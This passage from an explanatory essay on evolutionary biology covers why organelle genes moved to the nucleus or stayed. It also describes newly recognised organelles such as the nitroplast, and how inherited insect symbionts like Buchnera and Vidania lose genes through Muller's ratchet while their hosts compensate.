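If this explanation is right, very little chloroplast DNA should end up in the nucleus of a cell with only one chloroplast, because the cell can't survive losing it. Makai and colleagues measured how much of each species' chloroplast genome has a recognisable copy in the nucleus. The figure was about 0.3% for *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga with one chloroplast, and over 90% for maize and rice. This comparison exaggerates the effect, though, because maize and rice also have much larger nuclear genomes, with more room for useless DNA. *Arabidopsis* has many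 chloroplasts per cell but an unusually small nuclear genome for a flowering plant, and its figure was only 15%.

DNA sometimes moves into organelles too. *Nothing in Evolution Makes Sense Except in the Light of Genomics* cites organelle genomes that have acquired nuclear DNA, and plant mitochondria that take up DNA from their surroundings. But *Patterns of Genomic Integration of Nuclear Chloroplast DNA Fragments in Plant Species* describes traffic towards the nucleus as considerably heavier. An *Arabidopsis* cell also has about 1,500 copies of its chloroplast genome, so a gene that returned to one copy would have to spread to the rest before the chloroplasts could rely on it.

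Genes can end up in the nucleus even if the move brings no advantage, because DNA moves from organelle to nucleus but rarely back. Suppose a gene has a working copy in each place, and either copy is equally likely to break first. If the nuclear copy breaks first, the organelle still has the original, and eventually another copy reaches the nucleus and the process starts again. If the organelle's copy breaks first, the gene is almost certain to stay in the nucleus permanently. The organelle has a one in two chance of keeping its gene in each round, so its chance of still having the gene after ten rounds is one in 1,024. Constructive neutral evolution involves the same kind of bias.

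### Transferred, lost or replaced

An organelle can lose a gene without the gene moving to the nucleus. A bacterium living inside a cell may no longer need the gene. Or the host may have had its own gene for the same job, or picked one up from an unrelated bacterium, which made the organelle's version redundant. *Patterns of Genomic Integration* attributes most of the chloroplast's losses to redundancy with nuclear genes.

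Makai and colleagues compared the proteins encoded in the nuclei of eight plants and algae with those of more than 1,000 other organisms, and built family trees to identify the genes that came from cyanobacteria. They found 585 in *Arabidopsis*. *Nostoc*, a free-living relative of the plastid's ancestor, encodes about 5,400 proteins. Even if each of the 585 genes was a separate transfer, they would amount to only about 11% of a genome like that, and the chloroplast itself has kept 85 genes. The share transferred may be higher, because some transferred genes have probably changed beyond recognition and the ancestor may have had fewer genes than *Nostoc*, but far more genes still seem to have disappeared than moved to the nucleus.

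None of this would make it easier for the organelle to live outside its host, because a mitochondrion that uses a host protein in place of its own depends on the host as much as one whose gene has moved to the nucleus.

### What the cell gained by moving genes

The traditional explanation for gene transfer is that it rescues genes from Muller's ratchet, the build-up of harmful mutations in genomes that don't recombine. Organelle genomes recombine little, while sex reshuffles nuclear genes. Moving to the nucleus can also reduce how often DNA mutates in the first place. According to *Characterization of nuclear mitochondrial insertions in the whole genomes of primates*, mitochondrial DNA mutates about ten times more slowly once it is in a primate's nucleus.

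Kelly argues that this can't be the whole explanation. In many species, organelle genes don't mutate faster than nuclear ones, and chloroplasts largely escape the ratchet, probably because their many genome copies can correct one another. Yet chloroplasts lost about as many genes as mitochondria did. García Pascual, Nordbotten and Johnston (2023), in *Cellular and environmental dynamics influence species-specific extents of organelle gene retention*, note that self-pollinating and clonal plants have moved more mitochondrial genes to the nucleus than plants that cross with others. If recombination were the main benefit of moving, we would expect the opposite, because nuclear genes in self-pollinating and clonal plants gain the least from it.

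Kelly's own explanation is about energy. A cell has many more copies of its organelle genomes than of its nuclear genome, and it has to make all of that DNA. He uses figures of 5,000 mitochondrial genome copies for a human cell, 200 for yeast and 100 for *Arabidopsis*. Moving a gene of 1,000 base pairs to the nucleus would therefore save a human cell about 5 million base pairs of DNA. The cell would then have to spend ATP on importing the protein. Leaving out some smaller costs that Kelly includes, the move saves energy if

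(organelle copies − nuclear copies) × base pairs in the gene × ATP per base pair > protein molecules × amino acids in each × ATP per amino acid imported

A gene has three base pairs for every amino acid, so its length cancels out and only the number of protein molecules matters. Suppose making a base pair of DNA takes 100 ATP, a round figure, and importing an amino acid takes 2 ATP, which is within the range Kelly considers. A human cell would then save energy by moving any gene whose protein it needs in fewer than about 750,000 copies (4,998 × 100 × 3 / 2). For an *Arabidopsis* mitochondrial gene, the limit would be about 15,000 copies.

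Kelly ran a fuller version of this calculation on the genes of two living bacteria, as stand-ins for the ancestors of mitochondria and chloroplasts. Over a wide range of cell sizes and protein import energies, keeping a gene in the nucleus took less energy than keeping it in the organelle for most genes, but not for those encoding the most abundant proteins. Deleting unneeded genes also saves energy, so the calculation applies to genes that were lost as well as those that moved.

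But saving energy could favour only the last step of transfer. While both copies work, the cell spends energy on the extra gene and may already be importing its protein, and it saves nothing until organelle genomes without the gene have taken over. Szafranski thinks the process isn't purely neutral and that some advantage is involved, because organelle copies tend to disappear soon after a nuclear copy starts to work. Probably the constant supply of DNA produced the second copies, and selection then helped determine which copy survived.

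### Why some genes stayed

If genes are safer in the nucleus and take fewer resources to maintain there, it is odd that organelles still have any. One explanation is that some proteins are hard to import. Proteins that sit inside membranes are hydrophobic, meaning they repel water. When they are made outside the organelle, they tend to get stuck on the way in or end up in the wrong membrane.

Genes that have split in two give this idea some support. The gene *cox1* encodes the core of an enzyme that mitochondria use in respiration. In many protists, Szafranski reports, a short end piece of the gene, encoding about 25 amino acids, has moved to the nucleus. The main part, which encodes a protein section that crosses the membrane twelve times, has stayed in the mitochondrion in every known case. The gene *cox2*, which encodes another part of the same enzyme, has split into one piece that encodes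 a section in the membrane and another that encodes a section outside it. In some green algae only the second piece has moved to the nucleus, but in *Chlamydomonas* both have, so the barrier isn't absolute. Makai and colleagues point out that chloroplasts import some very hydrophobic proteins, including those that hold the chlorophyll that captures light.

The other main explanation is local control. Respiration and photosynthesis both pass electrons along a chain of proteins in a membrane. If the chain has too much of one protein and too little of another, electrons leak out and produce chemicals that damage the cell. Maier and colleagues give the example of a plant cell with 100 plastids, one of which is short of a protein. That plastid can make more if it has the gene itself. If the gene were in the nucleus, the cell would have to make more for all 100 plastids, leaving the 99 that were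 working properly with too much.

The best evidence for local control is that mitochondria and plastids kept the same kinds of genes, even though they descend from different bacteria and lost their genes separately. Both kept genes for the central parts of their electron chains and some of the genes for the ribosomes that make those parts. Maier and colleagues surveyed more than 300 plastid genomes and many mitochondrial ones, and found that the two organelles kept largely the same ribosomal genes. Most of the ribosomal genes kept in plastids encode proteins that attach early in ribosome assembly or help others attach, which may be why these proteins have to be made inside the organelle. The only mitochondria that have lost their genomes completely are those that no longer have an electron chain.

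That last fact fits both explanations, because the proteins of the electron chain are also very hydrophobic. A mitochondrion that loses the chain no longer has to import or regulate those proteins. Makai and colleagues add that the nucleus adjusts the production of many organelle proteins in response to the state of the chain, so local genes aren't the only way to control it.

García Pascual and colleagues modelled when a gene is better kept in the organelle than in the nucleus. In their model, an organelle needs varying amounts of a protein over time, and each location is judged by the total gap between what the organelle needs and what it has. A gene in the organelle responds quickly, but some of the organelle's DNA is damaged and produces nothing useful. A gene in the nucleus avoids this damage, but its protein takes time to arrive. When demand is steady, the delay hardly matters, so the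 nucleus is the better place for the gene. The model predicts that organelles should keep the most genes where demand swings widely at a moderate pace, as it does with day and night or with the tides.

Real gene counts roughly match this. Plants and seaweeds, which can't move away from changing light and tides, keep many organelle genes. Red algae have more than 200 protein-coding genes in their plastids, while most animals have 13 in their mitochondria, and parasites have fewer still. But parasites can take energy from their hosts, so they may need less from their mitochondria. Comparisons between large groups also provide only a few independent cases, and the groups differ in many other ways.

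### Younger organelles and the order of events

Mitochondria and plastids are too old to show clearly whether protein import or large-scale gene transfer came first. Two younger cases suggest that import comes first, even though it would seem to have no purpose until the nucleus has some of the organelle's genes.

The chromatophore of the amoeba *Paulinella*, which carries out photosynthesis, has about 870 genes left. Sørensen and colleagues estimate that it has lost around two thirds of its original genes, which would mean a loss of roughly 1,700. Only about 60 nuclear genes appear to have come from the chromatophore, or between 3% and 4% of the genes it lost. Another 170 or so nuclear genes came from other bacteria. Yet the chromatophore imports hundreds of proteins, most of them encoded by genes that originated in the host.

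Researchers first confirmed import into the chromatophore for two small proteins that help capture light. By using chemicals to block either the bacterial type of ribosome or the host's type, they showed that the host's ribosomes make both proteins, which then join others made inside the chromatophore. Using microscopy, they also found one of the two in the Golgi apparatus, which sorts proteins that a cell will release or send elsewhere. Mitochondria and plastids don't import most of their proteins through the Golgi, so *Paulinella* seems to have evolved its own route. Other imported proteins copy or repair DNA, which gives the host some control over the chromatophore's genome.

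The second case is the nitroplast. *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* is a single-celled marine alga that contains a cyanobacterium called UCYN-A. The cyanobacterium turns nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use, and the alga supplies it with carbon compounds. The two have evolved together for about 91 million years. UCYN-A can no longer photosynthesise, and it divides in step with the alga. *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024) reported that UCYN-A also imports proteins encoded in the alga's genome, and proposed that it is now an organelle, the nitroplast.

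To find these proteins, researchers separated UCYN-A from the alga and measured the amounts of different proteins in each. According to the American Society for Microbiology's *Beyond Endosymbiosis*, more than 350 proteins encoded by the alga were more abundant in UCYN-A than in the alga as a whole. Many fill gaps left by genes that UCYN-A has lost. About 62% have an extra section at the back end, which probably marks them for import. Yet researchers have found no gene in the alga's nucleus that came from UCYN-A.

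So large-scale import can exist without gene transfer, but this doesn't prove that transfer would have followed. Each alga has only one nitroplast, and cells with a single organelle tend to have very little organelle DNA in the nucleus. Transfer may therefore be rare in *B. bigelowii*, however long import has been going on.

A host can also send proteins into a temporary partner. *Rapaza viridis* is a single-celled predator that takes chloroplasts from the algae it eats and uses them for a limited time. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Stolen chloroplasts maintained by host-made proteins offer clues to plant cell origins* (2026) describes experiments in which proteins made by *Rapaza* entered the stolen chloroplasts and helped keep them working. These chloroplasts were already adapted to importing proteins, though, so *Rapaza* had less to evolve than the first host of a free-living bacterium.

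Protein import may have begun as a way for hosts to control bacteria. Gruber (2019), in *What's in a name?*, reports a suggestion by the biologist Eva Nowack that hosts first sent proteins into their symbionts to influence them, and that the symbionts could safely lose genes only after this. Sørensen and colleagues describe a living example in the cereal weevil, which has had its present bacterial symbiont for only about 20 million years. The weevil makes a small antimicrobial protein that enters the bacteria and restrains their growth. Some of the small proteins that *Paulinella* sends into its chromatophore are also toxic to bacteria at high doses. The early mitochondrial gene duplications that Kay and colleagues dated are also consistent with import starting early.

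### Where an endosymbiont becomes an organelle

A partnership can be stable even if the symbiont imports few host proteins. Some freshwater diatoms (a type of algae), including the genus *Epithemia*, contain nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria called diazoplasts, which are related to the nitroplast. The hosts pass them to their offspring in controlled numbers. But *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal a non-canonical model of organellogenesis* found only six host proteins in the diazoplasts of one species, and the diazoplast DNA in that species' nucleus was nonfunctional. The published version of the study, *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis* (Frail, Steele-Ogus and colleagues, 2025), presents this as a different way for an organelle to form.

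Sørensen and colleagues compare these cases and one more, a bacterium inside *Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled organism that lives harmlessly in insect guts.

| Partner and host | Age of partnership (million years) | Genome size (million base pairs) | Host proteins found in or on it | Working genes moved to the nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromatophore in *Paulinella* | 90–140 (disputed) | 1.0 | Hundreds | About 60 |
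| Nitroplast in *B. bigelowii* | 91 | 1.4 | More than 350 | None found |
| Diazoplast in *Epithemia* and relatives | 12–35 | 2.5–3.0 | 6 | None found |
| Bacterium in *Angomonas* | 40–120 | 0.8 | 7 | At least 1 |

The diazoplast is the youngest of the four and has the largest genome, so it could be at an early stage of the usual path rather than on a different one. The bacterium in *Angomonas* weakens that explanation, because it may be as old as the nitroplast and has a smaller genome, yet researchers have found only seven host proteins associated with it. Researchers may have missed some host proteins in both the diazoplast and the *Angomonas* bacterium. The diazoplast study detected only 6.5% of the proteins predicted from the host's nuclear genes, though Sørensen and colleagues consider it about as thorough as the studies that found hundreds of imported proteins in the other two.

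*The Nitroplast and Its Relatives Support a Universal Model* (2024) found that the nitroplast and two diazoplasts, like mitochondria and plastids, have mostly lost genes for less hydrophobic proteins and kept those for more hydrophobic ones. The nitroplast may have kept these genes because hydrophobic proteins are hard to import. But diazoplasts import almost nothing, so difficulty with import can't easily explain the same pattern in them.

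Biologists disagree about where to draw the line between endosymbiont and organelle. Nowack would call a symbiont an organelle once it has lost so many genes that it can't survive or multiply without imported proteins, provided that it also benefits the host and passes from parent to offspring. Gruber would treat the two partners as one species, and call the former symbiont an organelle, if they can no longer form new species separately. The chromatophore and the nitroplast are organelles by Nowack's test. The diazoplast probably isn't, but it could be one by Gruber's test if diazoplasts never move between host lineages.

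Opinion on the nitroplast has settled quickly. *Living together*, a 2026 review, treats it as a true organelle. Two other lineages of UCYN-A are probably nitroplasts too, according to *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A*, because they lack the same genes as the first lineage, which makes up for them with imported proteins. Nobody has yet measured protein import directly in the other two.

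### Which partner gene transfer binds

Gene transfer and protein import make an organelle heavily dependent on its host cell. A mitochondrion outside its cell would have no source for most of its proteins. To live independently again, it would have to recover hundreds of genes, and recovering only some of them would help little.

The host, by contrast, keeps the transferred genes even if it loses the organelle, because they are in its own nucleus. It can also put them to other uses. The one gene that *Angomonas* is known to have acquired from its bacterium now makes a protein that works in a different part of the cell. Makai and colleagues found that in flowering plants, proteins of cyanobacterial origin work in the mitochondria and the surrounding cell as well as in the chloroplast.

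The nitroplast and its host alga depend on each other unequally. The nitroplast needs hundreds of proteins from the alga, but Sørensen and colleagues note that the alga can lose its nitroplast in the laboratory when researchers supply it with nitrogen compounds. Protein import alone is therefore not enough to show that neither partner could do without the other.

A host can also exchange one partner for another. The cereal weevil's ancestors had a different bacterium, *Nardonella*, for tens of millions of years before the present one replaced it. Antibodies against the weevil's antimicrobial protein also react with *Nardonella* from another weevil species, so weevils may have used the same protein to control both partners. Some dinoflagellates (mostly marine protists) have replaced their original plastids with ones from other algae. *Plastid translocon recycling in dinoflagellates demonstrates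 the portability of complex plastids* reports that one dinoflagellate family took over the import machinery along with the plastids.

Genes and import machinery that evolved for one partner can therefore make it easier for a host to take on the next. If a host can't replace its organelle or live without it, there must be another reason, such as a product the host can't get elsewhere or other parts of the cell that have come to rely on the organelle.

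## How inherited symbionts lose genes and hosts compensate

Like organelles, *Buchnera* and other insect symbionts have lost most of their genes, but there is little sign that those genes moved to the host's nucleus. Moran suggests this is because animals pass on only the DNA in their germ line, the cells that produce eggs and sperm, and many symbionts live mainly in other tissues. A gene that entered the nucleus of an ordinary body cell would die with the animal. Insects and their bacteria must have become inseparable mostly through something other than gene transfer.

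In their "rabbit hole" account, Bennett and Moran describe that route as a loop. Insect mothers pass the bacteria directly to their young, which keeps the symbiont population small and clonal (each bacterium is a copy of one parent and gets no genes from other lineages). In such a population, genetic drift lets harmful mutations spread to every member. The host still needs the symbiont, so selection favours host compensation, meaning any change in the host that makes up for what the symbiont has lost or does badly. Once the host has taken over part of a job, the symbiont can lose more genes for that job without harm, and the loop starts again. Selfish mutations, which help a symbiont multiply at its host's expense, add to the damage the host must counter.

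### Muller's ratchet

The drift in this loop works through Muller's ratchet, a one-way build-up of harmful mutations named after the geneticist Hermann Muller. The individuals with the fewest harmful mutations form the population's least-mutated class. If each of them either dies childless or passes a new harmful mutation to all its offspring, the class disappears. Each such loss, called a click of the ratchet, leaves the population's best individuals with more harmful mutations than the best had before.

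In a sexual population, two parents with different harmful mutations can have a child with fewer than either, which can restore the lost class. Clonal offspring inherit all of their parent's mutations. A reverse mutation could remove one, but this is so rare that models of the ratchet usually omit it.

In 1978 John Haigh worked out roughly how large the least-mutated class should be:

*n*₀ = *N* · *e*^(−*U*/*s*)

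Here *n*₀ is the number of individuals in the class and *N* is the population size. *U* is the average number of new harmful mutations per individual in each generation, *s* is the fraction by which each mutation lowers fitness, and *e* is about 2.718. Mutation adds harmful changes and selection removes them, and the two balance when individuals have *U*/*s* harmful mutations on average.

Suppose *U* is 0.1, or one new harmful mutation for every ten births, and *s* is 0.01, so that each mutation lowers fitness by 1%. Individuals then have ten harmful mutations on average, and only about one in 22,000 has none. In a population of 1,000,000, the least-mutated class has about 45 members. In a population of 10,000, the expected number is 0.45, so the population soon loses this class.

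A class of 45 isn't safe either. As *Muller's ratchet with overlapping generations* (2013) explains, the size of the class goes up and down by chance, and sooner or later it reaches zero. *Diffusion approximations in population genetics and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (2021) treats any population with *n*₀ above one as clicking slowly, but slow is relative. Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, quote a formula that Haigh fitted to his simulations for the average number of generations between clicks:

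4*n*₀ + 7 ln(*U*/*s*) + 2/*s* − 20

For the class of 45, this gives about 380 generations (182 + 16 + 200 − 20). This is only a rough estimate, because Haigh found a simple relationship between class size and waiting time only for classes of up to about 25. At that rate, a hundred clicks would take about 38,000 generations and, if each lowered fitness by 1%, would reduce it to about 37% of its starting value.

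In a much larger population of 100 million individuals with the same mutations, the least-mutated class would have about 4,500 members. According to Etheridge and colleagues' analysis, selection would then push the class back towards its usual size so strongly that clicks would be extremely rare.

Free-living bacteria can have very large populations. An inherited symbiont can't easily benefit from large numbers, even if each insect contains many bacteria, because only some of them reach each offspring and those in one insect are close relatives. Bennett and Moran therefore treat the symbiont's genetic population size as depending largely on the number of hosts. When a host species splits in two, each resulting population is smaller, which reduces the symbiont's genetic population size further.

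The values of *U* and *s* in this example are illustrative. Etheridge and colleagues call the model "very naive" as biology, because it assumes that all mutations are harmful and have the same effect. The model explains why small clonal populations are at risk, but it can't predict how quickly a real symbiont will decay.

### Decay in symbiont genomes

The ratchet damages genes that a symbiont still needs. Genes that it no longer needs decay even faster, because selection no longer removes mutations that damage them. Bacterial mutations delete DNA more often than they insert it, so a broken gene eventually disappears and the genome shrinks. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* calls the ratchet one of the most widely accepted explanations for shrinking genomes in bacteria that live in hosts, but adds that the mechanisms are far from established.

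*Buchnera* has lost genes that seem essential to any bacterium, and *Aphids acquired symbiotic genes via lateral gene transfer* presents its survival without them as a puzzle. The missing genes include many that regulate growth and cell division. *Effect of Host Genotype on Symbiont Titer in the Aphid—Buchnera Symbiosis* infers that *Buchnera* can't control its own multiplication and that the aphid largely determines how many of the bacteria it carries.

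Moran compared the *Buchnera* genomes available in 2007 and found that their genes were still in the same order. The strains differed mainly in which genes they had lost and in the sequences of those they had kept. No strain had acquired a gene from another bacterium, so she calls the losses irreversible.

The remaining genes also work less well. Mutations in most insect symbionts tend to replace the DNA letters G and C with A and T. This changes the amino acids in nearly every protein, and many of the altered proteins are less stable and lose their shape more easily in heat. *Buchnera* constantly makes GroEL, a chaperone (a protein that helps other proteins fold correctly), in amounts that *E. coli* makes only during extreme heat. Bennett and Moran describe this as a partial remedy that uses a lot of energy.

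Gene loss also leaves symbionts less able to cope with heat. Few *Buchnera* genes still respond to heat, and the number of bacteria in an aphid falls sharply after a hot spell. Heat can kill insect symbionts at temperatures their hosts would survive, and carpenter ants can't live in some hot places because of their symbiont, *Blochmannia*. In pea aphids that live in steady cool conditions, a mutation that disables the heat response of one *Buchnera* gene has spread. *Extended genomes* (Hurst 2017) identifies the gene as *ibpA* and reports that aphids with different versions of it differ in heat tolerance.

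The smallest bacterial genomes known outside organelles come from planthoppers, another group of sap-feeding insects. The common ancestor of living planthoppers, which lived about 263 million years ago, had two inherited bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Vidania*. Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026) looked for these bacteria in 149 planthopper species. *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* reports their results, including two *Vidania* genomes of 50,141 and 52,460 base pairs. The smallest known before had about 108,000, and the *E. coli* strain described earlier has more than 4.6 million.

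The two tiny genomes contain 68 and 62 protein-coding genes of known function. Their ancestor had at least 169 genes and could make seven amino acids for its host, but these two strains can make only one, phenylalanine. Both have lost all the enzymes that attach amino acids to the molecules that carry them to the ribosome, so neither can build proteins without outside help. *Vidania* strains have only two to eight of the more than 30 genes that *E. coli* uses to copy its DNA. The smallest artificial genome that lets a bacterium grow on its own in a rich medium has 531,000 base pairs, more than ten times as many as either of the two genomes.

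The two genomes shrank independently, in lineages that separated about 263 million years ago, yet they kept almost the same genes. Selection must have kept the same small set of genes intact in both while the rest became dispensable, because drift alone wouldn't produce such a close match.

### How hosts make up for the losses

A bacterium with 62 protein-coding genes can survive only if something else makes up for the genes it lacks. Michalik and colleagues think that planthoppers supply many of the proteins *Vidania* needs to copy its DNA and build proteins, as cells do for their mitochondria, but they haven't identified those host proteins. The cells around the smallest *Vidania* they examined contain unusually many mitochondria, but it isn't clear why.

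Mealybugs, small sap-feeding insects related to aphids, provide more direct evidence. Their symbionts have lost most of the genes for building the cell envelope, the layers that surround a bacterium. Bennett and Moran report that the mealybug's own genome now contains such genes, which are highly active in the bacteriocytes. Psyllids, another group of sap-feeding insects, have similar genes. The insects acquired genes from various bacteria, so a host can replace what its symbiont has lost with genes from an unrelated source. The aphid protein found inside *Buchnera* cells also comes from a gene that originated in a bacterium other than *Buchnera*.

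In the citrus mealybug, *Planococcus citri*, one symbiont also compensates for another's losses. A second bacterium lives inside the cells of the older symbiont, *Tremblaya*. *Tremblaya* has lost parts of its machinery for building proteins and apparently uses products from the bacterium inside it. The insect, *Tremblaya* and the inner bacterium each supply something that the others lack.

Suppose breaking a symbiont gene would lower the host's fitness by 10%. Selection removes most hosts whose symbionts have the broken gene, so the working version persists. If the host then acquires a gene that does the same job, breaking the symbiont's copy no longer affects fitness. The symbiont's copy will probably decay before the host's, because symbiont genomes mutate quickly and don't recombine. After that, breaking the host's gene lowers the host's fitness by 10%. The host now has to keep a gene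 it could once have done without, and the symbiont depends on that particular host for one more function.

Nothing in this sequence harms the host, because compensation comes before the loss. Drift can also spread a harmful symbiont mutation first, and selection then favours a host change that repairs the damage. Living species usually have both the broken gene and its replacement, so it's hard to tell which came first. Michalik and colleagues say they would need to sample many more closely related species to work out the order in planthoppers. Mealybugs therefore show that hosts compensate, but not how often drift made compensation necessary.

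### When a nutrient pathway disappears

Sometimes an insect's food plants are rich in a nutrient that its symbiont also makes. If the insect feeds on them for long enough, selection no longer protects the symbiont's genes for making it, and those genes decay. The insect then has to keep eating food that contains the nutrient. Bennett and Moran think this happened in some aphids that feed inside galls, which are plant swellings where the sap is probably richer. The *Buchnera* symbionts of these aphids have lost the ability to make some nutrients, and the aphids may no longer be able to live on ordinary sap.

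*Comparative analysis of genome sequences from four strains of the Buchnera aphidicola* notes that *Buchnera* lineages differ in which amino acids they can make. Moran lists losses that affect the supply of arginine and tryptophan and the ability to convert sulphur into a usable form. An aphid whose *Buchnera* has one of these losses must feed on richer plants, alter its host plant's sap, or get the nutrient from an additional symbiont.

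A narrower diet could also speed up the ratchet. If an insect can live on fewer kinds of plants, its population may shrink, and so will its symbiont's. In the earlier example, a fall from 1,000,000 to 10,000 individuals reduced the least-mutated class from about 45 individuals to less than one. Bennett and Moran suggest that this could drive the host extinct. They also point out that most of these partnerships are millions of years old, so new host species must usually have formed faster than old ones died out.

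In planthoppers, a change in the host's way of life may have come before some of the gene losses in its symbiont *Vidania*. Some of the largest losses occurred in two families, Derbidae and Achilidae, whose young eat fungi instead of plant sap. One of the two smallest *Vidania* genomes comes from a derbid. That symbiont still makes only one amino acid, phenylalanine, which insects can turn into tyrosine to harden and darken their outer covering. The only *Vidania* in the study that can no longer make phenylalanine lives in *Meenoplus skotinophilus*, a planthopper found in caves. Michalik and colleagues suspect that a cave-dwelling insect has less need of a hard, dark covering, but they haven't tested this.

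### Why the decay slows down

If symbionts kept accumulating harmful mutations at the same rate, they would eventually become useless and die out, an outcome called mutational meltdown. Yet aphids have kept *Buchnera* for about 150 million years. *Twenty-nine newly sequenced genomes and a comprehensive genome dataset* reports that inherited insect symbionts usually lose genes early and, in many cases, then remain stable for a long time.

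Allen, Light and colleagues (2009), in *Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts*, tested whether older symbionts evolve more slowly by comparing how fast a ribosomal RNA gene changed in insect symbionts of different ages. The youngest, *Riesia*, has lived in the lice of humans and other primates for only 13 to 25 million years. Its gene changed at a rate of 19% to 34% per 50 million years, compared with only 1% to 2% in partnerships more than about 100 million years old. The age of the partnership accounted for 78% of the variation in rates.

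Allen and colleagues think selection becomes stronger as damage builds up. A mutation that a healthy symbiont could tolerate might disable one that already has many defects, and hosts with that symbiont would have fewer offspring. They acknowledge that differences in population size could also explain the pattern, but they had no population estimates to test this. The method may also exaggerate the pattern. An evolutionary rate is an amount of change divided by time, so if biologists underestimate a partnership's age, it will look younger and faster-evolving than it is.

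Later studies support the idea that selection still acts strongly on old symbionts. Silva and Santos-Garcia (2015), in *Slow and Fast Evolving Endosymbiont Lineages*, compared nine lineages of insect symbionts. Their rates of evolution differed by up to a thousandfold and decreased over long associations. *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria* examined 297 genes that all the louse symbionts in its sample had kept, and compared the rate of mutations in each gene that alter the protein with the rate of those that don't. Symbionts with smaller genomes had relatively fewer changes to their proteins. This suggests that selection was removing harmful mutations more effectively in them, which is the opposite of what the simplest version of the ratchet predicts.

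Gene loss and host compensation don't proceed at a steady rate. Michalik and colleagues argue that selection among hosts can almost stop gene loss once every remaining gene is needed, and that further losses usually follow a change in the host's life. The host may acquire another microbe that does the same job, change its diet, or acquire the necessary gene itself. *Vidania* lost the most genes in five planthopper lineages, four of which had also lost *Sulcia* entirely. In the two species with the smallest *Vidania* genomes, other bacteria have nearly complete sets of genes for making amino acids.

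This shifts some of the explanation from drift to host compensation. Drift can damage genes a symbiont still needs, but a well-established symbiont seems to lose whole functions mostly when something else can perform them. After each round of losses, the symbiont may become stable again with a smaller genome, or it may keep deteriorating. *Hodgkinia* seems to have kept deteriorating in periodical cicadas, where it has split into separate lineages that each have only some of the genes the insect needs.

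### Earthworms, stinkbugs and pathogens

*Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* calls this kind of dependence inevitable for symbionts that have small populations, do not recombine and accumulate harmful mutations. We can find out which of these conditions matter by studying symbionts that meet only some of them.

Many earthworms have a bacterium called *Verminephrobacter* in their excretory organs. The worm deposits it in the cocoon along with eggs and sperm, and the embryos take it in before they hatch. Lund, Kjeldsen and Schramm (2014), in *The earthworm—Verminephrobacter symbiosis*, estimate that the partnership is 62 to 136 million years old. One strain still has a genome of 5.6 million base pairs, longer than an *E. coli* strain's.

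Drift has affected *Verminephrobacter* too. Across 876 genes, the proportion of changes that alter proteins was on average 50% higher than in free-living relatives, a sign of weaker selection. Its ribosomal RNA gene has also changed about as fast as that of *Buchnera*. Yet it has few broken genes, and its genome shows no sign of shrinking.

Lund and colleagues propose that *Verminephrobacter* avoids genome decay because it can get genes from other bacteria. It lives outside the worm's cells and comes into contact with soil bacteria in the cocoon. Worms might also exchange symbionts when they mate, which would bring different strains together. Bennett and Moran state more firmly that both parents pass on the bacterium and that it still takes up foreign DNA. But in 2014 Lund and colleagues called the exchange at mating hypothetical and said researchers had yet to measure how much genetic mixing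 occurs.

*Verminephrobacter* differs from *Buchnera* in other ways that could also protect its genome. It has to survive in both the cocoon and the adult worm, so selection may preserve genes that a bacterium in a constant environment could lose. The worms also don't need it much. On a poor diet, 57% of cocoons from worms with the bacterium hatched, against 25% from worms without it. On a rich diet, the figures were 84% and 79%. *Evolution of the tripartite symbiosis between earthworms, Verminephrobacter and Flexibacter-like bacteria* reports that one genus in the same earthworm family probably lacks it. When hosts can live without a symbiont, there is weaker selection for them to evolve ways of supporting it.

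*Ishikawaella*, a symbiont of plataspid stinkbugs, also lives outside its host's cells, in the gut, but like *Buchnera* it has a reduced genome and proteins that evolve rapidly. A bacterium can evidently decay this way without living inside cells. The mother leaves a supply of the bacteria on her eggs, and her young swallow it. Moran explains that each insect therefore gets its bacteria only from its mother and normally has a single strain, so different lineages don't meet and exchange genes.

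In insects and other arthropods, the bacterium *Wolbachia* often moves between host lineages, exchanges genes with other strains and carries DNA from viruses. In filarial nematodes, a group of parasitic worms, it seems to pass only from parent to offspring. Its genome is smaller and more stable there, and the worms need it to develop normally.

| Symbiont and host | Where it lives | Contact with other strains or bacteria | State of the genome |
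|---|---|---|---|
| *Buchnera* in aphids | Inside cells | Very little | Severely reduced |
| *Ishikawaella* in stinkbugs | In the gut | Very little | Reduced |
| *Wolbachia* in nematodes | Inside cells | Apparently very little | Smaller and more stable than in arthropods |
| *Wolbachia* in arthropods | Inside cells | Frequent | Still gaining and exchanging genes |
| *Verminephrobacter* in earthworms | In excretory organs, outside cells | Likely, but unmeasured in 2014 | Not reduced |

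Genome decay is more closely associated with isolation from other bacteria than with life inside cells. *Verminephrobacter* has been inherited from parents for tens of millions of years without severe decay, so inheritance alone isn't enough to cause it. Decay like that in *Buchnera* therefore seems to require small, clonal populations with no outside source of genes. However, the evidence comes from only a few natural comparisons, and isolation often occurs alongside strong host dependence, as in nematodes.

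Bennett and Moran add another condition, that the symbiont must benefit its host. Pathogenic bacteria that can live only in hosts also lose genes, but far fewer than long-established beneficial symbionts do. Bennett and Moran argue that this is because hosts don't evolve ways to keep pathogens alive. A pathogen can lose genes for making substances it can reliably take from its host, but it must keep the genes it needs to invade, survive and spread despite the host's defences.

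Some newer findings make this condition less certain. In *Marked Genome Reduction Driven by a Parasitic Lifestyle*, Nakayama, Harada and colleagues (2025) describe two bacteria with strongly reduced genomes, which they infer are parasites of a dinoflagellate. *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers* reports a planthopper symbiont with only about 158,000 base pairs and no genes for making essential amino acids. It seems to contribute only a vitamin gene and a few genes for making the iron-sulphur clusters that many enzymes need. A symbiont may therefore have a very small genome even if its benefit to the host is small or doubtful. But a bacterium that has lost the machinery for copying its DNA or building proteins must get help from its host or another microbe, whether or not it provides anything in return.

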